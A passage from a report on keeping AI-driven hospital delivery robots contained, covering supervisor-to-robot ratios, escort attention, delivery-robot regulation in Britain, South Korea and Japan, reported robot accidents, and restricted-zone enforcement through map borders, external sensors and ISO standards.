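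Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long a person needs to restore it. If the hospital robot can work alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can supervise, is 4/1 + 1 = 5, because the other four can keep working while the supervisor helps one.

Researchers have found very different values for fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, depending on the robot and the task. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) obtained a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study with simulated robots in which the benefit of adding more robots began to diminish at about eight. These results are rather old and come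 from conventional robots, so they are a poor guide to how many AI-driven robots one person could supervise.

The bigger problem is that the estimate works only if the robots take turns. Five robots that each need one minute in five keep the supervisor busy every minute, with no slack. Suppose instead that they need help at random moments, independently of each other. When one calls, the chance that at least one of the other four also needs help is

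1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

So more than half the time, a robot has to wait or the supervisor has to abandon another. Waiting robots form a queue, which makes the problem worse. The stoppages also may not be independent, since a broken lift or a failed fleet server could stop all five robots at once.

A lighter workload reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much human help a single robot needed in four object-handling tasks, then estimated that one operator supervising ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. The paper warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. At 30.8%, if the robots called independently, about one call in four would come while another robot also needed help.

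A delay in human input matters more if the robot keeps moving while it waits. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots in parallel as they reached for objects among clutter. This saved the person a lot of time, but planning took slightly longer and the success rate was lower. The system waited 15 seconds on average for human input, which is no great problem for an arm that can pause over a table. A hospital robot that kept driving for 15 seconds would cover more than 22 metres, so any robot waiting for its supervisor should stand still.

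*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operation for automated vehicles, raises the question of how many extra operators a fleet needs when one operator takes over a vehicle. It could need as many as one for each of the other vehicles, because nobody is watching those any longer. Switching between vehicles also takes time. A supervisor who has to go to a stuck robot in person loses time walking too, a problem that *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) studies with a simulated farm. Two minutes of walking would raise the interaction time in the hospital example from one minute to three and lower fan-out from 5 to about 2.3.

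Neglect time also needs a stricter definition for containment. The four minutes in the example are how long the robot can go without getting stuck or falling behind. But a robot 15 metres from the server room can reach it in ten seconds. If nothing else would stop the robot, its neglect time is ten seconds at most. With an interaction time of one minute, fan-out is then less than 1.2, so one supervisor can safely manage only one robot.

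Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, use the example of a hospital delivery fleet to explain why a supervisor's attention needs managing. If one robot is doing something risky, the others should not distract the supervisor. They recorded where people looked while watching two robots through six video streams, then asked them why they had switched between views. The patterns differed between people, which suggests that a screen layout that suits one supervisor may not suit another. They did not set out to measure missed errors.

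### Ways to help the escort

Rotating escorts is the simplest remedy for declining attention. After the crash, Uber limited its operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. If the simulator results carry over, two hours is too long, because detection fell within 40 minutes. The Tempe operator had been on duty for about 45 minutes. A hospital could switch porters between escorting and other work about every half hour. The experiments show how quickly performance falls, but a test of whether breaks restore it would be stronger evidence for rotation. Rotation also can't make a porter better than a fresh observer, and even fresh observers miss some hazards.

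Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system. When the driver looks away for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB concluded that these changes begin to address the failures of oversight. The timing in Tempe suggests a chime might have helped. If it had sounded after the operator had looked down for three seconds, the car would have been about 60 metres from the pedestrian, and she would have had nearly two seconds to react before she needed to brake. A report on the 26.5-second glance might have reached a supervisor more than 20 minutes before the crash.

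Such systems still make many mistakes. The *Preface to the Special Issue* summarises a test of four algorithms that used measurements such as glances, speed and steering to judge whether drivers were distracted. They were right only about half the time when there was no distraction, and one fell to 30% when distraction was high. Even a perfect eye tracker would miss a porter who looks at the robot while thinking about something else. It is also easier to monitor a supervisor at a desk than a porter walking through a ward. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), which presents one such monitoring system, argues that a safety case for road tests must match the failures it expects to what human supervisors can manage in practice. The hospital would therefore need to work out in advance which wrong turns a porter could catch in time.

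Another approach is to present information by touch. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor simulated cars and drones using screens, a vibrating vest that indicated where hazards were coming from, or both. People rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, and their workload no higher. But the trials were short and people rated themselves, so it remains unclear whether they would catch more errors on a long shift. The simulation also supplied the hazard locations to the vest, so nothing had to detect them. A porter's handset could vibrate when the robot leaves its route, but only if some other system has detected the departure, and that system could stop the robot directly.

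Lowering the speed is the best-supported measure because its benefit follows from the formula. At 0.5 metres per second, the limit in the care-home trial, an attentive porter could stop the robot in about 0.9 metres. With five extra seconds of inattention, the robot would travel 3.4 metres before stopping, almost the same as with an attentive porter at the full speed of 1.5 metres per second. After the crash, Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and stopped suppressing emergency braking. It reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. But a 300-metre delivery would take the robot ten minutes instead of a little over three, so the porter would have to concentrate for three times as long.

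The last option is a switch that the escorting porter must keep pressed for the robot to move. If the porter faints, falls behind or leaves to help a patient, the robot halts without anyone having to notice a problem. The principle is sound, but measurements of how well it works with delivery robots are hard to find. The Tempe car had a loosely similar feature that disengaged the automated system if the driver's seat belt was unfastened, but the operator was wearing hers. This kind of switch can detect that the porter has gone, but a distracted porter can keep holding it.

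## Laws that made people walk beside machines, and why they were lifted

In 1865 the British Parliament required a person to walk in front of any vehicle that moved along a public road under its own power. UK Parliament's *Locomotive Act 1861* had required only two people to drive or conduct the engine, and a third if it pulled more than two waggons. The Locomotive Act 1865, whose main clauses Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reprints, raised the minimum crew to three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, help horses get past and signal the driver when to stop. The driver had to stop instantly if the walker, or anyone with a horse, raised a hand. The speed limit was 4 mph on open roads and 2 mph in towns.

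At 4 mph an engine takes about 31 seconds to cover 60 yards, so the walker could see a nervous horse long before the engine reached it. A porter beside the hospital robot doesn't get that advance warning. But someone walking ahead has their back to the machine and might not notice it turning off the road. The engine had a driver to prevent that, which is the main reason to be careful with the comparison. The British rule shows how lawmakers weighed the burden of an escort, but it is weak evidence of how well an escort contains a machine that steers itself.

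The UK Parliament relaxed the rule for England in 1878. The walker could now be as little as 20 yards ahead, a distance covered in about 10 seconds at 4 mph, and the new wording didn't mention a flag. Ministers seem to have missed the change. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, Henry Chaplin told the Commons in June 1896 that the law still required a red flag 20 yards ahead, and Lord Harris had told the Lords two months earlier that the man with the flag had to be 40 yards ahead. Local byelaws may account for some of the confusion.

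By then the rule covered machines that nobody had in mind in 1865. The courts had applied it to every vehicle not moved by a horse or a person's legs, so even a motor tricycle needed three attendants. Chaplin argued that Britain had fallen behind France and America, that foreigners held the chief patents, and that changing the law would create jobs and give farmers cheap transport. Most objections concerned heavy vehicles breaking up country roads, but one member, Humphreys Owen, wanted a speed limit and a second person in charge of large engines.

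Nobody in either debate gave accident figures. The nearest thing to safety evidence was one member's account of seeing motor cars run without accidents in France. Harris admitted to "legislating somewhat in the dark", since Britain had no experience of light vehicles. This inexperience was partly due to the rule itself, because hardly anyone would run a light vehicle that needed three attendants.

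The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* removed the walking escort only for vehicles under three tons that gave off no visible smoke. It required these vehicles to carry a lamp at night and a bell to warn people. It also let them travel at up to 14 mph, three and a half times the old limit, which by the stopping formula increases braking distance about twelvefold. A walking escort keeps a machine at walking pace, so a law that removes the escort may also remove a speed limit.

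Heavy engines still had to have attendants. *The Law of Locomotives*, a 1916 legal guide from Commercial Motor, lists two people to drive or attend to the engine and a third to accompany it and help anyone in charge of a horse. Someone also had to stay with an engine stopped on the road while its fire was lit.

### One person for every robot in South Korea

South Korea began trials of delivery robots on public pavements in 2019 under a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that exempts a company from particular rules for a limited time. The wheeled robots use AI to recognise obstacles and steer around them. They are much more like the hospital robot than a steam engine is, although published accounts don't describe a language model choosing their tasks.

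The Road Traffic Act classed delivery robots as vehicles, which kept them off pavements and crossings. Even a company with an exemption had to send a person out with each robot. *Falling Behind in Global Competition... Government Launches Initiative to Foster Delivery Robots* (Lee, January 2022) gives the official reason, which was that someone had to be there to control the robot in an emergency.

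Companies complained about having to pay people to follow their robots. Neubility, a start-up, ran robots from a 7-Eleven shop in Seoul and kept four employees there in shifts, from 10 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day. *New Industry Regulations Stuck in 'Analog'... Global Competitiveness Shrinking*, by Kwon, Kim and colleagues, describes them waiting in a cold, draughty space of 6.6 square metres. Companies also couldn't add robots without adding people, and a small fleet collects little driving data. Officials worried about foreign competition too. The British company Starship had more than 1,000 robots and had passed two million deliveries by October 2021.

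The complaint about data has some merit, because a company needs varied trips to find out where its robots fail. As in Britain in 1896, the rule limited the experience that might have justified changing it.

The argument for keeping the escort got less press attention. Officials promised to ease the rule in light of earlier trial results, but a person had walked with every robot in those trials. An accident-free record with escorts can't show that the robots would be safe alone, because the escorts may have prevented accidents. A better measure would be how often escorts had to step in, and what would probably have happened if they hadn't. Suppose escorts accompanied 2,000 deliveries and stopped the robot 20 times, and four of those stops prevented a collision. The accident count would be zero, but without escorts it might have been four. We found no published count of this kind from the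 South Korean trials.

On 28 July 2022 the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy announced that it would drop the requirement for personnel to accompany delivery robots on site. Lee reports in *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations...Removal of On-site Personnel Accompaniment Requirement* that a company capable of full remote control could name a remote manager as the person responsible, and that one manager could oversee several robots.

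A month after the change, a company called Mobin received a permit that still required safety staff to accompany its robot. The land and transport ministry had issued it under a separate scheme. Under the conditions published in Smart City Korea's *Self-driving delivery robot service*, Mobin had to designate the person on site as the driver, and that person had to hold a driving licence. The reason given in the permit was that a robot has no driver to answer for accidents and traffic violations, so it might be unclear who was liable.

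The escort was there partly to take responsibility. That is a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't make anyone safer unless the escort can stop the robot in time. A hospital that named its porter as the robot's driver would know whom to blame after an accident, even one that no porter could have prevented.

Mobin's other conditions did more for safety. The robot had to pass an indoor safety test, keep to a designated course on wide pavements, avoid busy hours and bad weather, and stop when pedestrians were near. It needed a sign and a voice warning, partly because people looking at their phones might walk into it. The trial had to stop immediately if the robot caused a pedestrian to have an accident.

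### What replaced the escort

Two changes in the law in late 2023 replaced the trial permits with a certificate. Shin and Jeong report in *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks* that a certified robot has the legal status of a pedestrian and so may use the pavement. It can weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel at up to 15 kilometres per hour, and its operator must carry insurance. One of the bills from August 2022 had proposed a weight limit of 60 kilograms, according to ETNews' *Proposed amendments to Road Traffic Act and Intelligent Robot Act*. At the same speed, a 500-kilogram robot has more than eight times the kinetic energy of a 60-kilogram one.

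The certificate requires a robot to pass 16 tests, including speed control, obstacle avoidance, road crossing, an emergency stop and, most relevant to containment, staying within the approved operating area. If a robot breaks traffic law, the police may fine the operator, according to IoT World Today's *Mobile Sidewalk Robots Approved in South Korea*. Together, the fine and the insurance serve much of the purpose of Mobin's designated driver.

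The tests, the insurance and the remote manager together cover most of the escort's formal duties, but they don't replace having someone there to move the robot. After an accident, staff at Neubility's control centre speak to people through the robot's microphone system but have to send a team to move it, according to Song (2024), in *Avoiding Obstacles and Slowing Down with ‘AI Eyes’*.

The law was still much the same in 2025. The version of the robot Act promulgated that October includes articles on certification, its revocation and compulsory insurance (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025). The delivery company Woowa Brothers obtained a certificate for its robot, Dilly, in June 2025. A Seoul newspaper report, *9차선 건넌 배달로봇, 현관 문턱은 못 넘었다* (김, 2026), describes Dilly crossing a nine-lane road and then waiting outside the customer's building. Pedestrian status lets a robot use the street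 but doesn't give it a right to enter buildings, so Dilly would need the agreement of the residents and the management office, and a connection to the entrance and lift systems.

Some certified robots still need a person nearby. Hyundai's MobED Pro, which weighs up to 132.5 kilograms and can travel at up to 10 kilometres per hour, received its certificate in June 2026. Shin (2026), in *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets*, reports that its remote control works only over a short-range radio link, so the robot has to stay within the operator's sight. It is also not allowed to use pedestrian crossings, because Hyundai applied without taking that test. This seems a sensible model for hospitals, because the certificate covers what the robot has demonstrated and the need for a person depends on what the equipment can do.

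### Staffing for twenty robots

Suppose a company runs 20 robots for the same 13 hours a day that Neubility's employees covered at the shop. The table compares the staff it would need, ignoring breaks. The response team of two is an assumption, and the ratio of one to four comes from Japan.

| Arrangement | People on duty at once | Person-hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| One escort for each robot | 20 | 260 |
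| One remote supervisor for five robots | 4 | 52 |
| One remote supervisor for five robots, plus a response team of two | 6 | 78 |
| One remote supervisor for four robots | 5 | 65 |

Moving from escorts to one supervisor for five robots saves 80% of staff hours, or 70% if the response team is counted, so companies had a clear reason to want the change. The head of Woowa's robotics laboratory says in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026) that the business should become profitable at about 2,000 to 3,000 robots. With 2,000 robots, one-to-one escorts would mean 2,000 people walking the streets at once, compared with 400 supervisors at desks.

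He also says the robots do about 99% of their driving themselves. If each robot needs a person 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two robots in a group of five need help at a given moment is

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.001

or about one moment in a thousand. By this measure, one supervisor for five robots is generous, and the fan-out estimate would allow many more. But the 99% is the company's own figure, and the robots may not need help independently. It also leaves out silent failures, in which nobody realised that a robot needed a person.

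### Japan and San Francisco

Japanese law classifies these machines as "remotely operated small vehicles", a category that already implies an operator somewhere else. An industry body, the Robot Delivery Association (ロボットデリバリー協会), checks each model against its safety standards. The company then sends the certificate to the public safety commission of each prefecture where it plans to operate. Nine companies obtained certificates between June 2023 and May 2026, according to the association's progress report to a government council, *活動報告* (2026).

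The same report describes one operator constantly watching four robots. The association is studying whether one operator could run more robots without watching them constantly. It also wants to know whether the other robots can keep moving while the operator deals with one of them. The South Korean announcement of 2022 allowed one manager for several robots, but the press report on it doesn't cover whether the rest can keep moving when one needs attention.

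Labour is a large part of Japan's motive too. The minutes of the council's 19 May 2026 meeting (経済産業省, *第１１回 自動走行ロボットを活用した配送の実現に向けた官民協議会 議事要旨*, 2026) open with the shortage of transport workers, especially outside the big cities.

Experimental robots face stricter rules. Japan's National Police Agency explains in *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験の取扱いについて* (2026) that nobody has yet established their technical safety, so a trial on a public road needs a permit from the local police chief. The chief must grant the permit if the trial meets the legal conditions, for instance because it is unlikely to obstruct traffic.

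San Francisco's early permit rule required an operator close to the robot, but its official text is hard to find, so the required distance and number of robots remain uncertain. SBS's *인간이 인도를 양보해야 하나요…배달 로봇 놓고 갑론을박*, citing the BBC, reports that San Francisco now allows delivery robots only in areas with little congestion, and that Toronto has banned them from pavements since 2021.

### Did accidents increase?

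We found no published accident figures comparing South Korean robots before and after the escort requirement ended. Such a comparison would be difficult because the requirement ended at different times in different schemes, while the number of robots, their software and their routes were also changing. Japan may eventually have better data. In May 2026, its association planned to collect accident reports on certified robots and revise its standards in response, but it had not yet started.

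The available evidence is mostly reassurance. In Song's article, which the manufacturer Robotis republished, a police official says there had been no accidents since the trials began in 2019. That period includes trials with and without escorts, so the accident record can't show whether escorts made the trials safer. Robotis's delivery robot, GAEMI, made more than 2,400 deliveries without an accident from May to early July 2024, while sending live video to a control room.

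That is encouraging, but it is a small number. If each delivery has the same independent chance p of an accident, the chance of n deliveries without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, a common upper limit when nothing has gone wrong yet. For 2,400 deliveries,

p ≈ 3/2,400 = 1/800

The record is consistent with an accident rate as high as one in 800 deliveries. At that rate, a hospital robot making 40 deliveries a day would have an accident every 20 days on average. The true rate may be far lower, but this record alone can't show that.

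Supporters of the robots would add that the alternative to a delivery robot is usually a person on a motorcycle. Smart City Korea's *자율주행 실외 로봇 배송 Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robots* (2023), a government brochure, states that 47% of food couriers have had a traffic accident and that robots are expected to reduce the number of accidents. This is a reasonable point about public safety, but it doesn't apply much to the hospital, because a porter carrying samples along a corridor is not doing a dangerous job.

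The claim that there have been no accidents is also out of date. In June 2026 a car turning right into a South Korean alley hit a delivery robot. A lawyer quoted in *우회전하다 '배달 로봇' 들이받았는데…'차 대 보행자' 사고일까?* (김, 2026) argued that the law treats the robot as a pedestrian, but that the driver was not at fault because the robot stopped where the driver couldn't see it. People in the alley had moved aside. An escort might have waved at the driver or pulled the robot out of the way.

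Accidents in the United States give a better idea of what an escort could do. In Jersey City in October 2025, a cyclist collided with a delivery robot and says he suffered concussion and a broken collarbone. He says the robot cut in front of him suddenly. If so, an escort would have had little time to react, but could have kept the robot at the scene afterwards. 이 (2026), in *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고*, reports that the robot tried to leave and finish its delivery, and that bystanders blocked it with their legs. The cyclist plans to sue, and the manufacturer has declined to discuss the details.

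In Chicago in March 2026, two robots from different companies smashed the glass of bus shelters. Video showed a robot trying to drive on over the debris, according to 아시아경제's *버스정류장 들이받고 와장창…美 배달로봇 사고에 불안 확산*. Nobody was hurt, and one of the companies, Coco, said the collision was its first with a structure in more than a million miles. ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란* also reports that a train struck a Coco robot that had stopped on a railway track in Miami, and that in 2022 a robot drove through a police cordon at the scene of a shooting.

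An escort would probably have helped most in these slower cases. Someone walking with the robot could have turned it back at the police tape or, if its wheels could turn, pushed it off the track. After a collision, the escort could have kept it still. These cases come from a handful of news stories about robots from several companies, so they don't show how often such incidents happen.

### The humanoid robot in Macau

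In March 2026, police in Macau led a humanoid robot away after it frightened a woman of about 70. Kalinga TV's *Humanoid robot escorted away by police in Macau after startling elderly woman* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and reports that it came up abruptly behind her. It didn't touch her, but she went for a medical check because she was in shock. The police returned the robot to its operator.

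Accounts differ on what the operator was doing. Kalinga TV supposes it was a demonstration or a test, with the operator either controlling or overseeing the robot. A social media post reproduced in the same report describes a man out for an evening walk with his robot, and a woman who shouted at him. No police statement or other first-hand account was found, so it isn't clear how close the operator was to the robot, whether he could stop it or whether it was steering itself.

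If he was beside the robot, his presence did not keep it from frightening the woman. A stop button might not have helped either, because the robot frightened her by approaching, and the harm was done once she noticed it. He could have kept the robot from getting any closer, and he could explain to her what it was. The police also had someone to return the robot to, and the designated driver in Mobin's permit serves roughly the same purpose.

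To prevent the fright, someone would have had to walk ahead of the robot and speak to the woman before it reached her. The 1865 Act gave the walker this job for the sake of horses. A porter escorting the hospital robot past frail or confused patients may also need to speak to them first, and would have to look away from the robot to do so.

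## Restricted zones and how a robot is kept out of them

While a porter is warning a frail patient, they aren't watching the hospital robot, so something else has to keep it out of the server room. A restricted zone does this only if something detects the robot crossing the boundary and stops it. The table lists four ways to enforce a zone, from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What detects a crossing | What stops the robot | If the robot's AI or map is wrong |
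|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule or approved route | A person who sees the robot and knows the rule | That person, or a later ban | The robot goes in, and someone may complain |
| Border on the robot's own map | The robot's navigation software | The same software | The software may detect nothing |
| Sensors outside the robot | A fixed scanner or light curtain | A separate controller that cuts the power | The sensors still work |
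| Wall or cage | Nothing has to | The wall | The wall still works, unless the robot can open or break it |

### Written permission and an approved route

Stanford University's *Outdoor Robot Policy* (2020) is a thorough example of route approval, though other rules cover robots inside buildings. Anyone who wants to run a robot on the campus must apply in writing, stating where the robot will travel, where it will stay when idle, its timetable, any past collisions or fires, the network it uses and the information it collects. Safety and transport staff then walk the proposed routes and refuse the request if they find a danger that the operator can't easily reduce. Otherwise, a committee reviews the request, and the Provost (a senior university official) or a delegate decides. Robots on land leased to the university's hospitals, or within a quarter of a mile of it, also need the agreement of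 the hospitals' facilities managers.

The step most worth copying is walking the hospital robot's route with a list of forbidden rooms. Someone who does this may discover that the server room door stands open every afternoon because the room gets hot.

Once a robot is running, the policy relies mostly on complaints. Stanford can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason, which prevents the next trip but doesn't stop a robot that is already in the wrong place. The operator must also carry at least $2 million of liability insurance per occurrence. These rules give the operator a reason to keep the robot on its route, but they don't correct errors in the robot's map.

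### Borders on the robot's own map

Most mobile robots already carry a map, so a restricted zone can be marked on it. *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (Sprute, Rasch and colleagues, 2017) proposed "virtual borders" for people who want to keep a cleaning robot off an expensive carpet or out of a bedroom. Some commercial products already used magnetic strips on the floor or infrared beacons, which Sprute and colleagues considered intrusive and inflexible. The older devices have one advantage for containment, because a robot detects them directly and so doesn't need to know its own location.

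A virtual border changes the robot's occupancy grid map, which divides the floor into small cells and gives each one a probability that something solid occupies it. The cells were 2.5 centimetres across in one set of experiments. The robot's route planner avoids occupied cells, so it will not plan a route through a server room if the map shows the whole room as occupied.

Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017), in *Virtual Borders*, define a border as a triple:

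V = (P, s, δ)

P is a chain of points on the floor joined by straight lines. It can close on itself, as around a carpet, or remain open, in which case the software extends its two ends across the map. The seed point s shows which side of the line the user wants to change, and δ is the occupancy probability to write there. The software finds the area A, which contains all the cells connected to the seed point without crossing the line, and produces a new map:

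M_new(x, y) = δ if (x, y) is in A, and M_old(x, y) otherwise

For the server room, the hospital would draw a line across the doorway, put the seed point inside the room and set δ to 1. Users can add any number of zones, because each new map can serve as the starting map for the next border. *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2019) suggests that a δ of 0.75 could one day mean that a robot should avoid an area unless it has to go there. That would be a bad setting for the server room, because the robot's software would decide when it had to go in.

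Sprute and colleagues tried several ways for a user to mark the border of a restricted zone. In the first, the user led the robot along the border with a cube covered in visual markers, and the robot recorded its own path. *This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) replaced the cube with a laser pointer. The team then tried a tablet, on which the user selected points on a live picture of the floor and saw the border appear over it. The 2019 version went back to the laser pointer but added ceiling cameras to follow the spot, so users no longer had to wait for a slow robot.

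To compare the cube, the laser pointer and the tablet, they asked 15 people with little knowledge of robots to exclude a carpet measuring 2 by 1.25 metres. The tablet took 40 seconds on average, the laser pointer 112 and the cube 129. They measured accuracy with the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap between the drawn area and the true area by the total area the two cover:

J = |drawn ∩ true| / |drawn ∪ true|

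A perfect drawing would score 100%. Drawings made with the tablet averaged 68.5% and those made with the other two methods about 66%, which was not a significant difference. A rectangle 13 centimetres too small on every side would score about 68.5%. Practice helped, and one experienced user averaged 85.3% with the tablet.

In the 2019 study, another 15 people drew three borders each by two methods, 90 in all, and got eight wrong. All eight errors were misplaced seed points, a more serious kind of mistake. Some participants didn't understand where to put the point, and others weren't concentrating and noticed the error afterwards. At the hospital, a seed point on the wrong side of the line would block the corridor and leave the server room open. Somebody would probably notice when the robot could no longer plan a route down the corridor, but the hospital should check for the mistake before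 then.

Sprute and colleagues also checked that a border changed the robot's behaviour. The robot planned a path across the carpet before they added the border and a path around it afterwards. This is good evidence that the method works for a conventional robot that can locate itself and whose planner has no reason to cross the border.

The idea of putting rules into the map has since spread. ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software, includes a "keepout filter" for marking areas the robot should avoid. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) converts operating policies written in ordinary language into penalties that the planner counts for crossing cells on a ROS 2 map. The policies changed the robot's routes in tests, both in simulation and on a physical robot. *NORM-Nav* (2026) uses four map layers, which cover obstacles, the meaning of objects and surfaces, which side of an object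 to pass, and speed.

A ward manager could change a zone much more easily in plain language, but the software might misinterpret the instruction. The benchmark in *Natural-Language to Nav2* counts accepted semantic errors, where the system accepts a conversion that doesn't match the instruction. For example, software might read "keep out of the server room during maintenance" as permission to enter at all other times. A zone that only adds a penalty to a route carries another risk, because the planner may still cross it if every other route has a higher total penalty. The hospital should therefore make the server room impassable, and someone should check the finished map before the robot uses it.

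### How much margin the border needs

A border in the right place can still be too close to the door. The robot's position estimate is never exact, and the robot needs room to stop. Adding the position error e to the stopping-distance formula gives the margin:

margin = e + vτ + v²/(2a)

Suppose the position error is 0.10 metres and the delay before braking is 0.2 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, with the braking distance of 0.75 metres from the porter example,

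margin = 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.15 metres

So the robot has to begin stopping when its software estimates that it is 1.15 metres from the door, measured from the foremost part of the robot. If the software tracks the robot's centre and the robot is 0.8 metres long, the margin grows by 0.4 metres, and an outstretched arm adds more. If a user draws the border 13 centimetres too close to the door, that mistake alone exceeds the whole allowance for position error.

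These distances are hard to keep in a corridor, where the robot may have to pass within a metre of the door on every trip. The easiest remedy is slowing the robot near the zone. At 0.5 metres per second, the margin is only 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.28 metres.

No practical margin is large enough to make up for a badly wrong position estimate. Suppose two stretches of corridor look the same to the robot's laser scanner, and the software places the robot three metres behind its true position. When the software calculates that the door is 1.15 metres ahead, the robot is already 1.85 metres past it. If the robot was heading straight into the server room, it would travel another 1.05 metres before stopping, 2.9 metres inside.

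The robot might not stop even then. If the pharmacy door is three metres before the server room on the route, the robot will turn in at the server room when its map shows it turning in at the pharmacy. The log will record an ordinary delivery, and the border check can't reveal the error because it relies on the same wrong position. A robot can sometimes detect that its scanner readings don't match the map, but this is least likely to help in corridors that look alike, or when the robot leaves a lift on the wrong floor and the floors have the same layout.

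The tablet experiments included a milder version of this problem. Sprute and colleagues had aligned the tablet's coordinates with the robot's map by hand, and a small rotation between the two affected every border. The laboratory was only about six metres long, but in a 30-metre corridor a one-degree rotation would move a border at the far end by about half a metre.

A mistake by the AI model matters less if the model only chooses destinations and separate software plans the routes. If the model picks a restricted server room, the planner finds no route into it on the map. But a model that turns camera images directly into movement may not use the map.

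### Sensors outside the robot

A scanner or light curtain fixed to the corridor wall detects the robot's true position and can signal a safety controller, separate from the robot's computer, which cuts power to the wheels by radio. With the same delay and brakes as before, the sensor has to detect the robot at least 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres before the door. That is only 10 centimetres less than a border on the map requires, but a robot whose estimate of its own position is wrong by three metres will stop in the same place as one whose estimate is correct.

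The sensor has to distinguish the robot from the people in the corridor. If it reacts to nurses with trolleys, it will stop the robot needlessly many times a day, and staff will be tempted to switch the sensor off. The radio link is another weak point, but having the robot stand still whenever it loses the signal, as the humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested did, removes most of that risk.

Factories already use such sensors in place of fences. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) explains that a "robot cell" under the current ISO standard, ISO 10218, need not have a fence or cage. Safety scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead. These options aren't equivalent for containment, because a fault in the rest of the robot may also affect its safety functions.

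Newer products are starting to connect robots more closely with their safeguards. A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in July 2026 describes controllers from Fort Robotics that combine information from several sources, including sensors around the workspace, so that a humanoid can respond in more nuanced ways than stopping. In the same report, a senior director at the chip designer Nvidia says that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" have to communicate often. This could prevent many needless stops. But relying more on exchanges with the main computer also gives a fault or an intruder in that computer more ways to affect the safety system. A hospital that wants to protect its server room would do better with a simpler sensor that receives no information about the robot's plans.

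### What the ISO standards mean by a zone

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines its own terms for zones in ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), its safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. These trucks include the wheeled robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses.

| Zone in ISO 3691-4 | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Operating zone | A defined area where the truck works, which signs, floor markings, fences or the navigation system may indicate |
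| Operating hazard zone | A part of the operating zone where the truck could endanger a person, for example because there is little clearance |
| Restricted zone | An enclosed space for trucks that is meant to keep unauthorised people out |
| Confined zone | An enclosed space for trucks that is meant to keep all people out |
| Public zone | A space open to anyone, without training or instruction |

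ISO's restricted zone keeps people away from the truck, while the hospital's is meant to keep the robot out of a room. A fence can do both, but someone who designs it only to keep people out may not check whether the truck could push through it.

The zone type affects how a truck may move. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's guide to the previous edition, describes, for example, a truck with more than 500 millimetres of clearance on both sides and ahead. The truck may travel at its full rated speed while its people-detection system is active. When that system is muted, the limit falls to 0.3 metres per second, the area becomes an operating hazard zone, and the floor needs markings or the truck needs extra warnings. At 0.3 metres per second, the hospital robot would stop in about 9 centimetres.

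According to TÜV Rheinland, the controls for braking and for detecting people must reach performance level d, the second highest of five grades of reliability. The standard sets no such level for steering. This makes sense for avoiding collisions, because a truck that steers the wrong way will still brake for a person in its path. But it is a serious gap for containment, because a steering error could take a robot through the wrong doorway into a server room, and if the room is empty, nobody will trigger the brakes.

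ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, typically arms. According to The Robot Report, Part 1 covers the robot's design, and Part 2 covers how to integrate it into a workplace and safeguard the people there. The 2025 revision was the first major one since 2011, and according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, it explicitly states requirements for safety functions that the old text only implied.

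An engineer's review in ELE Times praises a figure in the new edition that shows a robot's maximum, restricted, operating and safeguarded spaces. The maximum space is everything the robot's moving parts could reach. Limiting devices, such as mechanical stops, hold the robot to a smaller restricted space. The operating space is the part of the restricted space, or all of it, that the robot uses for its normal task. Fences or sensors mark out the safeguarded space. The restricted space comes closest to containment, since a mechanical stop limits an arm whatever its program commands. But this depends on the arm being bolted to the floor, because the area an arm can reach moves with it if it is mounted on wheels.

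The hospital robot is an arm on wheels, and neither standard fully covers it. Part 2 of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) excludes the movement of robots mounted on driverless trucks or other mobile platforms, as well as places where the public has access. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but not the additional hazards of working in public zones, for which it refers to ISO 13482. A corridor full of visitors seems to be a public zone. Anyone who claims that a hospital robot is safe because it complies with one of these standards should specify which part of the robot and which corridor the standard covers.

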